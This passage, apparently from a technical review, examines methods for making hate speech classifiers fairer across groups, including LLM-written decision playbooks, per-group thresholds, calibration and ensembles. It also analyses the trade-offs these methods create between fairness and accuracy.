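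Newer evidence also points to weaker protection for some groups. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tests eight prompted models on hate speech against different groups, pooling thirty prompts per model to limit the effect of any one wording. The average AUC was 0.69 for LGBTQ targets and 0.67 for Christians, but 0.58 for Black people and 0.57 for women. All eight models did worst on either Black people or women. The models were poor classifiers for every group in this test. Still, together with Wang and Song's results, these findings suggest that the weakness on women is not specific to one test suite.

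### Rules learned from mistakes

A fairness trigger has one advantage over these instructions, which is that its tuning starts from the classifier's measured errors. In November 2026, *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* applied that principle to written rules. Its method, LEDGER, leaves both the platform's official policy and the model that classifies posts unchanged. It adds a "decision playbook", a list of ten or so rules for difficult cases:

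1. The classifying model labels 480 training posts using the policy alone.
2. A stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon or Claude Opus 5.5, reads its mistakes, along with posts it got right, and writes rules. Each rule says when it applies and when it does not.
3. Within each section of the policy, exceptions come before violations. The classifying model must check first whether, say, a slur is friendly banter between members of the group, and only then whether it is an attack.
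4. The classifying model labels the posts again and cites the rule behind each verdict. For every rule, the system counts the mistakes it fixed and the correct verdicts it spoiled.
5. The system keeps the reliable rules, deletes useless ones and has the stronger model rewrite the rest, for up to three rounds.

A rule counts as reliable if at least 80% of the verdicts that cite it are correct, at least 80% of the verdicts it changed changed for the better, and it causes no net increase in false positives for the groups. The system then picks the playbook with the highest value of

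macro F1 − 0.25 · max(0, rise in FPR − 0.10) − 0.25 · max(0, fall in the worst class's F1),

averaged over the training posts and 200 validation posts. The FPR here covers non-hateful posts about any of the tracked groups. The formula penalises a playbook only if this rate rises by more than ten points, and it gives no reward for lowering it or for bringing the groups closer together.

On HateXplain, the rate fell a long way all the same. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrongly labelled 56 of 137 non-hateful posts about the groups as hate speech with the policy alone, and 23 with the playbook, a drop from 40.9% to 16.8%. F1 for hate speech rose from 72.0 to 77.4, and accuracy over the three labels (hate speech, offensive and normal) from 60.2% to 68.6%. These are the false positive rates by group:

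| Group | Non-hateful posts | Policy only | With playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay people | 29 | 31.0% | 0.0% |
| Women | 29 | 13.8% | 0.0% |
| Africans | 23 | 60.9% | 34.8% |
| Muslims | 19 | 57.9% | 21.1% |
| Refugees | 17 | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Jewish people | 11 | 81.8% | 63.6% |
| White people | 9 | 44.4% | 22.2% |
| Arabs | 4 | 25.0% | 0.0% |

The playbook reduced errors for every group, which most debiasing methods don't do, but it didn't make error rates much more equal. The largest difference between two groups fell only from 68 percentage points to 64. That difference is uncertain because the data include only 11 posts about Jewish people, but Africans also still had an error rate of 34.8%, while the two largest groups had no errors. The study doesn't report false negative rates by group, so it isn't clear which groups, if any, lost protection from hate speech.

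Non-hateful posts can still be offensive. In training, the two rules that removed false positives for the groups did so by moving posts from "hate speech" to "offensive". One of them covers hostile stereotypes that do not dehumanise a group, and only 30 of the 63 verdicts that cited it were correct. A site that also deletes offensive posts would gain less from these rules than the main figures imply.

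The layout of the rules seems to matter more than repeated rewriting. In the main HateXplain experiment, the first draft scored best. When the stronger model instead wrote a plain list of rules from the mistakes alone, the FPR for the groups fell even further, to 7.3%, but F1 for hate speech fell from 72.0 to 57.7. The list corrected 89 verdicts but made 96 correct ones wrong. Repeatedly rewriting a whole playbook, with correct examples available, gave almost the same accuracy as LEDGER (68.4%) but a higher FPR (27.7%).

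The researchers then gave the playbooks to two models that had played no part in writing them. Each cell shows the FPR for the groups, followed by macro F1:

| Classifying model | Policy only | Playbook by Gemini 4 Argon | Playbook by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 40.9% / 58.9 | 16.8% / 68.4 | 26.3% / 66.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48.9% / 58.3 | 33.6% / 65.0 | 28.5% / 64.1 |
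| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% / 52.9 | 26.3% / 67.9 | 32.9% / 64.9 |

Both measures improved for every pair. This is much stronger evidence of transfer than the evidence for text triggers, because the three models differ in family or size, while the trigger transferred only between two copies of BERT. An operator can also read a playbook, correct it and show it to users who appeal. However, the rule cited in a model's output is not proof of what caused the verdict. The playbook also adds 550 to 700 tokens (words or parts of words) to every request.

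On a second dataset, Social Bias Frames, the playbook raised the false positive rate (FPR) instead of lowering it. With the policy alone, Flash-Lite mostly erred by missing implied stereotypes, so the new rules made it stricter. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 80.0%, but the FPR for the groups rose from 7.4% to 18.5%, or from two of 27 posts to five. That is too few posts to say much about the size of the increase, but the direction makes sense because the method targets the most common mistakes. When the researchers removed the ten-point allowance from the formula, the FPR was 14.8%, still higher than with no playbook, and macro F1 was 69.0, slightly below the 69.5 with the policy alone.

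## Ensembles, thresholds and calibration on top of existing classifiers

An operator who sees only a classifier's scores can still make its decisions fairer. The simplest way is to move the threshold. Other methods correct the scores or feed the scores of several classifiers into a small new model. Researchers call these methods post-processing, and they also work on commercial services that don't give access to the classifier's weights.

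### A threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues proposed giving each group its own threshold. In an invented example, a classifier scores 1,000 texts about group A and 1,000 about group B, and 200 in each set are hateful. The table gives the share of texts that score above each threshold:

| Threshold | A, harmless | A, hateful | B, harmless | B, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 42% | 94% | 20% | 89% |
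| 0.5 | 30% | 90% | 10% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 85% | 5% | 68% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 75% | 2% | 50% |

With a threshold of 0.5 for both groups, the false positive rate is 30% for group A and 10% for group B. Raising group A's threshold to 0.7 lowers its rate to 10%. The site then flags 80 harmless texts about group A instead of 240, but it misses 50 attacks on the group instead of 20.

The operator could also set the thresholds at 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B, which makes both FPRs 20%. The site wrongly flags 320 texts in total, the same as with a single threshold, and misses 52 attacks instead of 60. But wrongly flagged texts about group B double from 80 to 160. Which group ends up worse off depends on whether the FPRs are equalized at a high or low level.

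Hardt and colleagues measured the cost of different fairness criteria on 301,536 American credit scores, with race as the group. A lender using one threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of the highest possible profit. The lender kept 92.8% with separate thresholds that gave creditworthy people of every race the same chance of a loan, 80.2% under equalized odds, and 69.8% under demographic parity.

### Equalized odds by chance

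In the example, thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5 equalize the FPRs, but the classifier still misses 25% of attacks on group A and 20% of those on group B. It separates hateful from harmless texts better for group B, and changing the thresholds doesn't alter that. Hardt and colleagues propose randomly worsening the results for the group for which the classifier works better. The site flags every text about group B that scores above 0.6, none that scores below 0.4, and a random third of those in between. Group B's FPR stays at 10%, since 5 + (20 − 5)/3 = 10, and its detection rate falls to 68 + (89 − 68)/3 = 75%, the same as group A's.

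This is levelling down, because the site misses ten more attacks on group B and nothing improves for group A. Two people who post the same comment may also get different verdicts, an objection that *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) raises against such methods.

The results can be worse when the operator has only the classifier's verdicts, not its scores. The example classifier used earlier to explain the fairness measures had an FPR of 20% for group A and 2.2% for group B, and caught 80% of attacks on both. A linear program can find the most accurate correction that satisfies equalized odds. This correction leaves the verdicts for group A unchanged. For group B, it cancels about 5% of the flags and flags 18% of the texts the classifier had passed, which lowers accuracy from 96% to 80%.

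Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this loss of accuracy, because an operator can reduce it only by building a classifier that works better for the group it serves worst. They recommend their correction only when better data or features are no longer an option.

### Tests on toxic comments

In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned fourteen language models to detect toxicity and tested three corrections: one applied to the classifier's verdicts, a tuned threshold shared by all comments, and the Fair Score Transformer. The last replaces the classifier's scores with new ones that stay as close as possible to the originals while keeping the differences between groups below a limit, ε. The operator then tunes a single threshold for all comments.

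Their groups were comments that mention religion, race or gender, each compared with comments that don't. They measured the gap in FPR and the gap in recall and reported the larger. These are the gaps for BERT on Civil Comments, in percentage points:

| Comments mentioning | Before | After the Fair Score Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Any religion | 18 | 8 |
| Muslims | 20 | 11 |
| Jewish people | 6 | 6 |
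| Any race | 10 | 9 |
| Black people | 13 | 11 |
| Any gender | 10 | 5 |
| LGBT people | 15 | 15 |

At its best, the method halved the gap and lowered accuracy by only 2%. It ran in minutes on an ordinary computer. But the researchers fitted it only to the broad groups, and it did not help with comments about Jewish or LGBT people. Tuning the threshold alone sometimes helped on Civil Comments but not on HateXplain.

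When Baldini and colleagues trained DeBERTa-large on HateXplain from different random starting points, the fairness gap for religion ranged from 11 to 30 points, while balanced accuracy stayed between 79% and 80%. An operator who trains a model several times and keeps the fairest version might therefore reduce the gap as much as a correction would.

Setting a separate threshold for each identity worked poorly in Surana's 2026 experiments with DistilBERT. The aim was to bring each group's error rate close to that of comments that mention no identity. The gap fell only from 19.9 to 19.7 points for comments about white people, and it grew from 9.3 to 11.2 for comments about Muslims. Surana blames harmless comments with extremely high scores, but such scores were rare under standard training. A more likely reason is that the classifier's AUC within that group was only 0.763, so the scores of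 harmful and harmless comments overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them well.

### Calibrated equalized odds

A moderator who wants to know how likely a text is to be hateful cannot use random verdicts. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, therefore asked how equal error rates can be if the scores stay calibrated within each group. Calibration and equalized odds conflict when base rates differ, so their method equalizes only one error rate across groups, or one weighted sum of both.

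They also replace error rates with averages of scores. The generalized FNR is the average of 1 − score over a group's hateful texts. To raise it for the better-off group, the method ignores the classifier for a random share α of that group's texts and gives each of them the group's base rate as its score:

α = (g₁ − g₂) / (g_base − g₂),

where g₁ and g₂ are the generalized FNRs of the worse-off and better-off groups, and g_base is what the second group's would be if every text got the base rate.

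If the generalized FNRs are 0.5 and 0.3 and the better-off group's base rate is 20%, then g_base is 0.8 and α is 0.2/0.5, or 40%. A randomly chosen 40% of texts about that group therefore get a score of 0.2, whatever they contain. An explicit death threat has a 40% chance of going unflagged at any threshold above 0.2. The scores remain calibrated because 20% of those randomly chosen texts are hateful.

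Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other method can satisfy both conditions with fewer errors, which they find concerning. The combination was workable in only some of their tests, and they suggest that it may be better to choose one goal. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) lists a common software version of the method as having no fairness guarantee. The method suits moderation particularly badly, because groups with equal average scores can still receive different verdicts. In the example, the generalized FPR rises from 0.075 to 0.125, yet a site with a threshold of 0.5 would flag fewer harmless texts about the group than before.

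### Guessing the group

Group thresholds and both random corrections work only if a text's group is known when it is classified. *Fairness in Deep Learning* (2019) describes this as a serious weakness, since real systems usually lack that information. A word list can find many of the groups a comment mentions, but the operator has to rely on a detector for dialect.

Errors in detecting the group weaken the correction. Suppose a detector recognises 70% of the texts about group A in the first example and mistakes 10% of those about group B for texts about A. If these errors are unrelated to the hate speech scores, thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5 give FPRs of 16% and 9.2%, so about a third of the original 20-point gap remains. With dialect, the errors may matter less, because the detector probably misses the tweets with the fewest features of AAE, which the hate speech classifier is also less likely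 to flag wrongly.

*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) includes a version for cases where group membership is unknown, which uses a model's joint estimates of group and label. Post-processing usually made groups more equal than fairness methods applied during training did, though the training methods could be more accurate. Calibrating the estimates before post-processing made the results fairer.

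A text can also mention several groups. Ten identities give 1,024 combinations, too many to set a separate threshold for each. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows that the best rule needs only one adjustable number per group, and that the numbers for all the groups a text mentions determine its threshold.

### Objections to treating groups differently

American discrimination law distinguishes deliberately treating people differently by race from applying a neutral rule that has unequal effects. Separate thresholds reduce unequal effects, but they do so through something close to deliberate different treatment. It is unclear how far this matters for moderation, because the best-known of these laws concern jobs, housing and credit. A threshold that depends on the group a comment mentions doesn't sort users by race, since anybody can write about Muslims, but a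 threshold for AAE comes much closer to doing so.

The ethical objection is that two comments with the same score should get the same verdict. One reply is that the same score may correspond to different probabilities for comments about different groups. Surana's standard classifier was well calibrated on comments without identity terms, but its calibration error was 13.4 points higher on comments about Jewish people and 8.7 points higher on those about gay or lesbian people.

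That reply fails once the scores are calibrated. A comment with a 60% chance of being hateful then stays up if it mentions one group and comes down if it mentions another. Hardt and colleagues argue that this difference can still be justified, because a group shouldn't suffer for the classifier's uncertainty about it. The method moves the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision maker. Their argument is persuasive for loans, where the lender loses money. On a social media platform, much of the burden falls on the people under attack, such as the targets of the 30 additional attacks on group A that the site misses in the first example.

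Measures based only on scores, labels and groups can't show whether a correction is justified. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations in which all three are identical. In a hate speech version, one classifier treats the word "gay" itself as evidence of abuse, while the other relies only on hostile wording, which happens to be more common in comments about gay people. Correcting for the group would remove a bias from the first classifier but introduce one into the second. The measures give the same result for both, so someone has to examine what the classifier responds to.

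Group thresholds are also open to abuse. If comments that mention a certain group get a higher threshold, a user can add the group's name to an insult to keep it online.

### Calibration for every group

Recalibration adjusts a classifier's scores to match the observed share of hateful texts. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T. Platt scaling replaces the logit g with a·g + b, so it can also shift all scores up or down. Surana tried temperature scaling on three classifiers and found that the best T was 1 each time, which leaves the scores unchanged. A single correction for all texts can't fix scores that are wrong only for comments about a few groups.

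Multicalibration requires the scores to be calibrated within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. For every group and every score v,

average of (y − v) over the group's texts with score v = 0.

In *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025) achieve this approximately with standard software. They train many small decision trees to minimise the squared loss, the average of (score − y)². Each tree tests at most two conditions on a text's score and groups, then adds a correction to the score. For example, one tree might subtract 0.1 if the score is at least 0.6 and the comment mentions Muslims.

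The experiment used DistilBERT on Civil Comments with eight identity groups. The table shows the calibration error for the worst group. MCBoost and LSBoost are older methods that first round the scores to a fixed set of values, so their results depend on how many values the operator allows.

| Correction | Worst group's calibration error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.119 |
| Correct averages for each group only | 0.071 |
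| MCBoost | 0.065 to 0.091 |
| LSBoost | 0.037 to 0.046 |
| Decision trees | 0.025 |

The squared loss fell from 0.0589 to 0.0516, so the scores became more accurate overall. This agrees with a 2018 theorem, described in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023), that a classifier can become multicalibrated without increasing its squared loss. Part of the gain may come from ordinary recalibration, because the trees can also correct the scores for all comments. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) extended multicalibration to data with incomplete labels and included Civil Comments among its tests.

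Multicalibration doesn't equalize error rates and can widen the gap between them. If comments about gay people are toxic more often than others with the same wording, their multicalibrated scores have to be higher. Many other methods try to remove this use of identity as evidence. Any bias in the labels also carries over to the scores. Multicalibration therefore suits a site where moderators read the scores, if the labels are sound.

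### Leaving doubtful texts to people

The term "reject option" refers to two different methods. One reverses uncertain predictions in favour of minority groups, and it did badly in the reprogramming experiments. The other, also called abstention, makes no prediction for uncertain texts and passes them to a moderator.

Abstention can avoid the conflict between fairness criteria. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) shows that a system allowed to defer some cases can equalize the FPR, FNR and PPV across groups among the cases it decides. But it may have to defer more texts about one group than about another, and decisions on the deferred texts take longer.

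Most sites would simply defer the texts with scores nearest 0.5. Surana measured what this does under standard training. The last four columns give each group's error rate minus that of comments without identity terms, in percentage points:

| Comments classified automatically | Overall error | White | Muslim | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | 19.9 | 9.3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 90% | 2.41% | 13.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
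| 80% | 1.26% | 13.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| 70% | 0.75% | 11.4 | 3.7 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

Deferring three comments in ten removed most of the errors and nearly closed the gaps for women and men. For comments about white people, more than half of the gap remained, because many of the classifier's errors had high-confidence scores. For example, it scored the harmless sentence "His skin is white like the Clintons" at 0.91.

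Fairness training can make it useless for a classifier to defer low-confidence comments to human reviewers. After group DRO, which trains for the worst-off group, the classifier's error rate on the comments it still decided rose as it deferred more. Its low-confidence verdicts were no more likely to be wrong than the others. Operators who rely on human review have reason to check for this before switching to a classifier with better fairness scores.

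### Sending AAE to a second classifier

A correction based on scores can't add knowledge that the classifier lacks. Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, therefore added a specialist for AAE:

1. A general BERT classifier judges every tweet. If it finds nothing toxic, the tweet passes.
2. If it flags the tweet, a dialect detector estimates the probability that the tweet is in AAE. Below 60%, the flag stands.
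3. Otherwise a second classifier decides. This is a BERT model that first trained on unlabelled tweets by African American users and then on the labelled AAE tweets in the hate speech data.

The second classifier can cancel flags but never add any. The researchers tested the system on the Davidson and Founta tweets and on two combined datasets, one labelled for toxicity and one for hate only. The averages below are over ten training runs:

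| Data | Classifier | F1 | FPR, AAE | FNR, AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | BERT | 97.9 | 30.8% | 0.2% |
| | With specialist | 97.8 | 26.2% | 0.4% |
| Founta | BERT | 89.6 | 22.9% | 0.1% |
| | With specialist | 89.6 | 18.3% | 1.6% |
| Combined, toxic | BERT | 89.0 | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| | With specialist | 88.7 | 27.7% | 1.6% |
| Combined, hate | BERT | 52.2 | 3.5% | 52.4% |
| | With specialist | 51.6 | 0.8% | 79.5% |

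On the first three datasets, the FPR on AAE fell with almost no loss in F1. But the test sets contain only about 13, 17 and 26 AAE tweets that annotators labelled harmless, so the improvement amounts to less than one tweet per run in each case. Halevy and colleagues recognise the problem and also compare the shares of tweets flagged in each dialect, which don't depend on labels. On the combined toxicity data, AAE tweets were 2.85 times as likely as others to be flagged before the change and 2.78 times as likely after it.

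The specialist had a much larger effect on the hate data, and it made the results worse. The system missed four out of five AAE tweets labelled hateful, up from about half. Some of these labels may be wrong, but the general classifier's F1 of 52 suggests that neither model had learned the category well.

The researchers read all 17 AAE tweets that the system misclassified in one run and judged six of the labels to be wrong. Two other errors show a danger of routing by dialect. Both tweets were abuse aimed at Black people, and one was written in imitation dialect. The general classifier flagged both, but the detector misidentified them as AAE and the specialist classifier did not flag them.

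### A small model on top of three classifiers

*Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (Sturman, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built at Google that doesn't require group labels when it classifies a text. It sends each text to three existing classifiers and feeds their 34 scores, for qualities such as "insult" or "identity attack", into a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees and has on the order of a thousand parameters. The forest returns scores for hate, toxicity, sexual content and violence, according to the policy its training labels follow. One of the three classifiers is Detoxify, but the other two are proprietary, so outsiders can't fully reproduce the results.

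The researchers took a moderation dataset from OpenAI, added prompts written by a language model, and used the same model to rewrite the texts so that they referred to other groups. For example, "My Muslim friend went to mosque" might become "My Hindu friend went to temple". They used another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to flag versions that no longer made sense or deserved a different label. After manual review, they removed 43 of about 16,000 prompts.

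Two measures work without a threshold. Average counterfactual variance (ACV) compares versions of the same text. If Cᵢ is the set of scores for all versions of text i, then

ACV = average over i of Var(Cᵢ).

If "my sister is gay" scores 0.6 and "my sister is straight" scores 0.2, the variance is 0.04. Sliced averages (SA), which are separate average scores for a group's safe and unsafe texts, show which group has the problem. A high average on safe texts corresponds to a high FPR, and a low average on unsafe texts to a high FNR.

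The correction uses an earlier method called Fair Data Reweighting:

1. Train a first random forest on the original data and calculate the sliced averages on a validation set.
2. Give each group i a loss Lᵢ, which is SA for safe texts and 1 − SA for unsafe ones.
3. Draw extra training texts from the data with rewritten versions, separately for safe and unsafe texts, choosing group i with probability exp(βLᵢ) / Σ exp(βLⱼ).
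4. Add the safe and unsafe extras to that data with weights λ_safe and λ_unsafe, and train the forest again.

The setting β determines how strongly the extra texts favour the worst-treated groups. If two groups have losses of 0.3 and 0.1, the first supplies 55% of the extra texts at β = 1 and 88% at β = 10. In a test on unsafe texts about sexual orientation, raising β from 1 to 50 reduced the largest difference in sliced averages from 0.122 to 0.074. Raising it to 500 reduced the difference only slightly more.

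The weights λ need careful tuning. With the other settings fixed, the ACV on safe texts rose by 2,045% at λ_safe = 0.01 and fell by 30% at λ_safe = 1. At the smaller value, the extra unsafe texts presumably dominated, so the forest learned to give high scores to texts about the groups mentioned in those unsafe texts.

These are the changes from the first forest to the corrected one:

| Harm | ACV | Area under precision-recall curve, original test | Same, with rewritten versions |
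|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | −66.2% | −1.8% | +13.9% |
| Violence | −61.9% | −0.1% | +12.8% |

The paper's text gives slightly lower gains for the last column, 13.7% and 11.0%. A 66% drop in variance means the typical spread in scores between versions of a text narrowed by about 42%, because variance is a squared quantity. In one example, the hate score of a request for advice to someone coming out as gay fell from 0.50 to 0.02. The score of a request for a threatening letter to Latinos rose from 0.11 to 0.94, so the forest did not simply lower every score.

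The corrected forest also relied less on "identity attack" and "sensitive topic", two scores that were higher for safe texts about Black people. Together, these scores had accounted for about 70% of the first forest's hate verdicts.

The corrected forest lost only 1.8% and became much more consistent, but it was trained on both rewritten and reweighted texts, while the first forest was trained on neither. Much of the 13.9% improvement could therefore come from training on the kind of text that the second test contains. Sturman and colleagues also report only relative changes, not error rates for each group, so a site can't tell how many harmless posts the method would keep from being flagged at the site's own threshold.

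The forest does not take the text itself as input, which limits what it can correct. If every useful score is biased in the same way, it has no better input, and the researchers expect its performance to drop sharply. A major update to one of the classifiers may also require retraining the forest. An operator whose ensemble uses Perspective's scores will lose that input when the service closes.

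## Why fairness gains cost accuracy, and when they do not

Almost every debiasing method has lowered accuracy in at least one experiment. One reason to expect this is that the most accurate classifier that treats groups equally can't be more accurate than the most accurate classifier of any kind. But that compares two ideal classifiers on the same data, and real classifiers are not ideal. A measured loss can follow arithmetically from a conflict between the fairness criterion and the base rates. It can also have three causes that are not matters of arithmetic: the method removes useful information, the test labels are wrong, or the classifier has less data to learn from.

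### The floor under demographic parity

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that demographic parity forces a classifier to make errors whenever base rates differ. For one group, let p be the base rate, r the share of texts flagged and e the share misclassified. If the classifier made no errors, r would equal p. Each false positive raises r by one text and each false negative lowers it by one, so

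|r − p| ≤ e.

Demographic parity means that r is the same for both groups. Adding the two inequalities gives

e_A + e_B ≥ |p_A − r| + |r − p_B| ≥ |p_A − p_B|.

The last step holds because going from p_A to p_B by way of r can't be shorter than going directly.

In this example, 50% of the texts about group A and 10% of the texts about group B are attacks. If a site flags the same share of texts about each group, its error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 40 percentage points. The operator can only choose how to split the errors between the groups. If the site flags 30% of the texts about each group, both error rates are at least 20%. If it flags 10%, it can classify every text about group B correctly, but it misses at least 400 of every 500 attacks on group A. If it flags 50%, it can catch every attack, but it wrongly flags at least 400 of every 900 harmless texts about group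 B.

Overall accuracy can hide poor performance on a small group. If one text in twenty concerns group A, missing 80% of the attacks on that group lowers overall accuracy by just 2 points.

The invented classifier used earlier to explain the fairness measures had these base rates and error rates of 20% and 4%. They add up to 24 points, so parity would add at least 16. For the Civil Comments mentioning homosexual people and those mentioning women, the floor is 14.7 points. A classifier that only comes close to parity has a lower floor:

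e_A + e_B ≥ |p_A − p_B| − |r_A − r_B|.

Zhao and Gordon also trained a network on census data to predict whether people earned $50,000 or more, with an adversary trained to predict their sex. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much, a difference of 19.7 percentage points.

| Weight of the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates (points) | Gap in share predicted to be high earners (points) |
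|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5 | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 | 2.8 |

The theorem doesn't explain the loss here, because even without an adversary, the error rates added up to 27.5 points, well above the 19.7 that exact parity requires. The bound would therefore have allowed parity with no additional errors. Most of the fairness gain also came with little loss of accuracy. A weight of 5 removed more than four fifths of the gap and raised the overall error by 0.9 points. Raising the weight to 50 removed another 0.4 points of the gap and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

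### Why equalized odds has no floor

Under equalized odds, both groups have the same true positive rate, TPR = 1 − FNR, and the same FPR. The share of texts flagged in a group is then p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR, and the difference between the groups is

r_A − r_B = (p_A − p_B) · (TPR − FPR).

A perfect classifier has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so the shares flagged differ by as much as the base rates, and the inequality above gives a floor of zero. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) conclude that equalized odds avoids the trade-off, and they prove that under it the gap in shares flagged never exceeds the gap in base rates.

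If an operator demands both criteria, the left side of the same formula must be zero, so TPR must equal FPR whenever base rates differ. The classifier then flags harmless and hateful texts at the same rate, which makes it useless. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves this for scores and representations too. It also shows that a classifier can be useful if fairness is only approximate, but the more base rates differ, the more fairness the operator must give up for the same predictive power.

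Even without such a floor, equalized odds can reduce accuracy, because a classifier may have to do worse on the group it handles best. Zhao and colleagues trained representations that hide group membership separately among positive and negative examples. Their method was more accurate than its rivals on balanced data. On an imbalanced dataset, as hate speech datasets usually are, it equalized the groups' accuracy but lowered overall accuracy.

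### Useful signals and shortcuts

Some features reveal both the target group and the label. Suppose a post contains a slur that names its target. The other words make the post 40% likely to be hateful, and the slur multiplies the odds by four, which raises the probability to 73%. A method that hides the target from the classifier will tend to hide the slur as well, and the score drops back to 40%. This loss of accuracy would also occur on a platform whose texts differed from the test set.

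Other features predict the label only because of how researchers collected the data. Removing them lowers accuracy on a test set with the same skew and raises it on data without it. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* demonstrates this with an artificial version of Civil Comments. Whether a comment mentioned gender matched its label 87.5% of the time in the training comments and was unrelated to the label in the test comments. A standard classifier was 88.6% accurate on validation comments with the skew and 72.6% on the test comments.

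The researchers did the same with three image datasets, each with a misleading attribute (here, gender) and a second attribute (here, religion) that affected how strong the misleading pattern was. Standard training was less accurate for one half of the second attribute than for the other. Averaged over the four datasets and two methods, resampling and group DRO, these were the results:

| Groups used in training | Accuracy, worse-off half | Gap between halves (points) |
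|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 6.4 |
| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| Misleading attribute and label | 77.9% | 3.2 |

Balancing by the attribute behind the shortcut made the classifiers both fairer and more accurate, while balancing by the attribute that showed the gap didn't help because it left the shortcut in place. In hate speech detection, a developer who finds a gap between comments about two religions therefore has to find out which pattern the classifier is using before deciding whether to balance by religion. Resampling and group DRO still beat standard training when the researchers corrupted up to half of the group labels, though results got worse above 10%.

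This is good evidence that fairness need not reduce accuracy, but the skew was strong and absent from the test set. The skew on a real platform is probably in between. A developer can learn more by testing the old and new classifiers on two sets, one with the platform's own mix of texts and one in which every group has the same share of hateful texts. If the new classifier loses accuracy only on the first, it has probably stopped using a link between group and label. If it loses accuracy on both, it has also become worse at recognising hate.

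### Wrong labels and missing examples

Biased test labels can make accuracy appear to fall when it hasn't, as may have happened in Zhou and colleagues' relabelling experiment. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) try to lessen this problem in *FFB*, a benchmark of fairness methods, by reporting AUC and average precision as well as accuracy. That can't help much, because all three metrics use the same labels.

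Only the texts that two classifiers label differently affect the difference in their accuracy, so researchers can compare them by relabelling those texts instead of the whole test set. If the classifiers disagree on 300 of 10,000 test tweets, AAE speakers can settle which is more accurate by relabelling those 300 without knowing which classifier gave which label.

Balancing a dataset by discarding texts can remove most of it. In Idrissi and colleagues' data, making harmless and toxic comments equally common among those that mention no identity requires discarding 84% of them. This may barely reduce accuracy, since a classifier trained on a random third of the Founta tweets was almost as accurate as one trained on the full set. But having less data can harm fairness before it harms accuracy. When Baldini and colleagues trained language models on growing parts of Civil Comments, accuracy levelled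 off while the gap in error rates generally kept shrinking. On HateXplain, which is much smaller, accuracy was still rising and the gap went up and down. Weighting or repeating examples keeps all the data, but the model may memorise the repeated ones.

### How to recognise levelling down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) explains levelling down through an imaginary cancer test that misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. The hospital can first classify more Black patients with uncertain results as high risk, which catches more cancers but causes some false alarms. When further changes of this kind would reduce accuracy too much, a gap remains, which the hospital can still close by telling some high-risk white patients that their risk is low. This helps nobody, but it satisfies a fairness criterion that only compares the two groups' rates of missed cases.

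In an example from *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023), one classifier catches 50% of the attacks on one group and 60% of those on another, while a second catches 65% and 95%. A measure based on the ratio between groups rates the first as fairer, although the second protects both groups better. In the paper's experiments, many fairness methods narrowed the gap by making results worse for the best-off group or for both the best-off and the worst-off. Once the evaluation accounted for these losses, the methods showed no consistent improvement over standard training.

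To detect levelling down, researchers need to report every group's FPR and FNR before and after debiasing. In this invented example, three methods each cut the FPR gap from 12 points to 4:

| | Group A, FPR | Group A, FNR | Group B, FPR | Group B, FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 25% | 8% | 15% |
| Real improvement | 12% | 25% | 8% | 15% |
| Levelling down | 20% | 25% | 16% | 15% |
| One error for another | 12% | 40% | 8% | 15% |

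They would look equal in a paper that reported only the FPR gap. Adding overall accuracy wouldn't be enough to tell them apart either, particularly if group A is small.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) uses a stricter test, which requires that no group's error be higher than under standard training. For hate speech, it makes sense to apply this test to the FPR and the FNR separately, because otherwise a drop in false flags could offset a rise in missed attacks. In the table, only the real improvement passes this test.

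In almost any comparison, some group will look slightly worse by chance. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured how often this happens by rerunning a standard classifier on census data with a new random seed, which changed both the random choices in training and the sample of data. In 55% of the cases where the rerun happened to narrow a gap between races or sexes, results for combinations of race and sex got worse. A rise in one group's error rate is therefore meaningful only if it exceeds the usual difference between runs.

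One method still clearly levelled down, reducing performance overall without helping the worst-off group. Separate thresholds tuned for equalized odds lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both overall and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points overall and by 3.2 points for that group.

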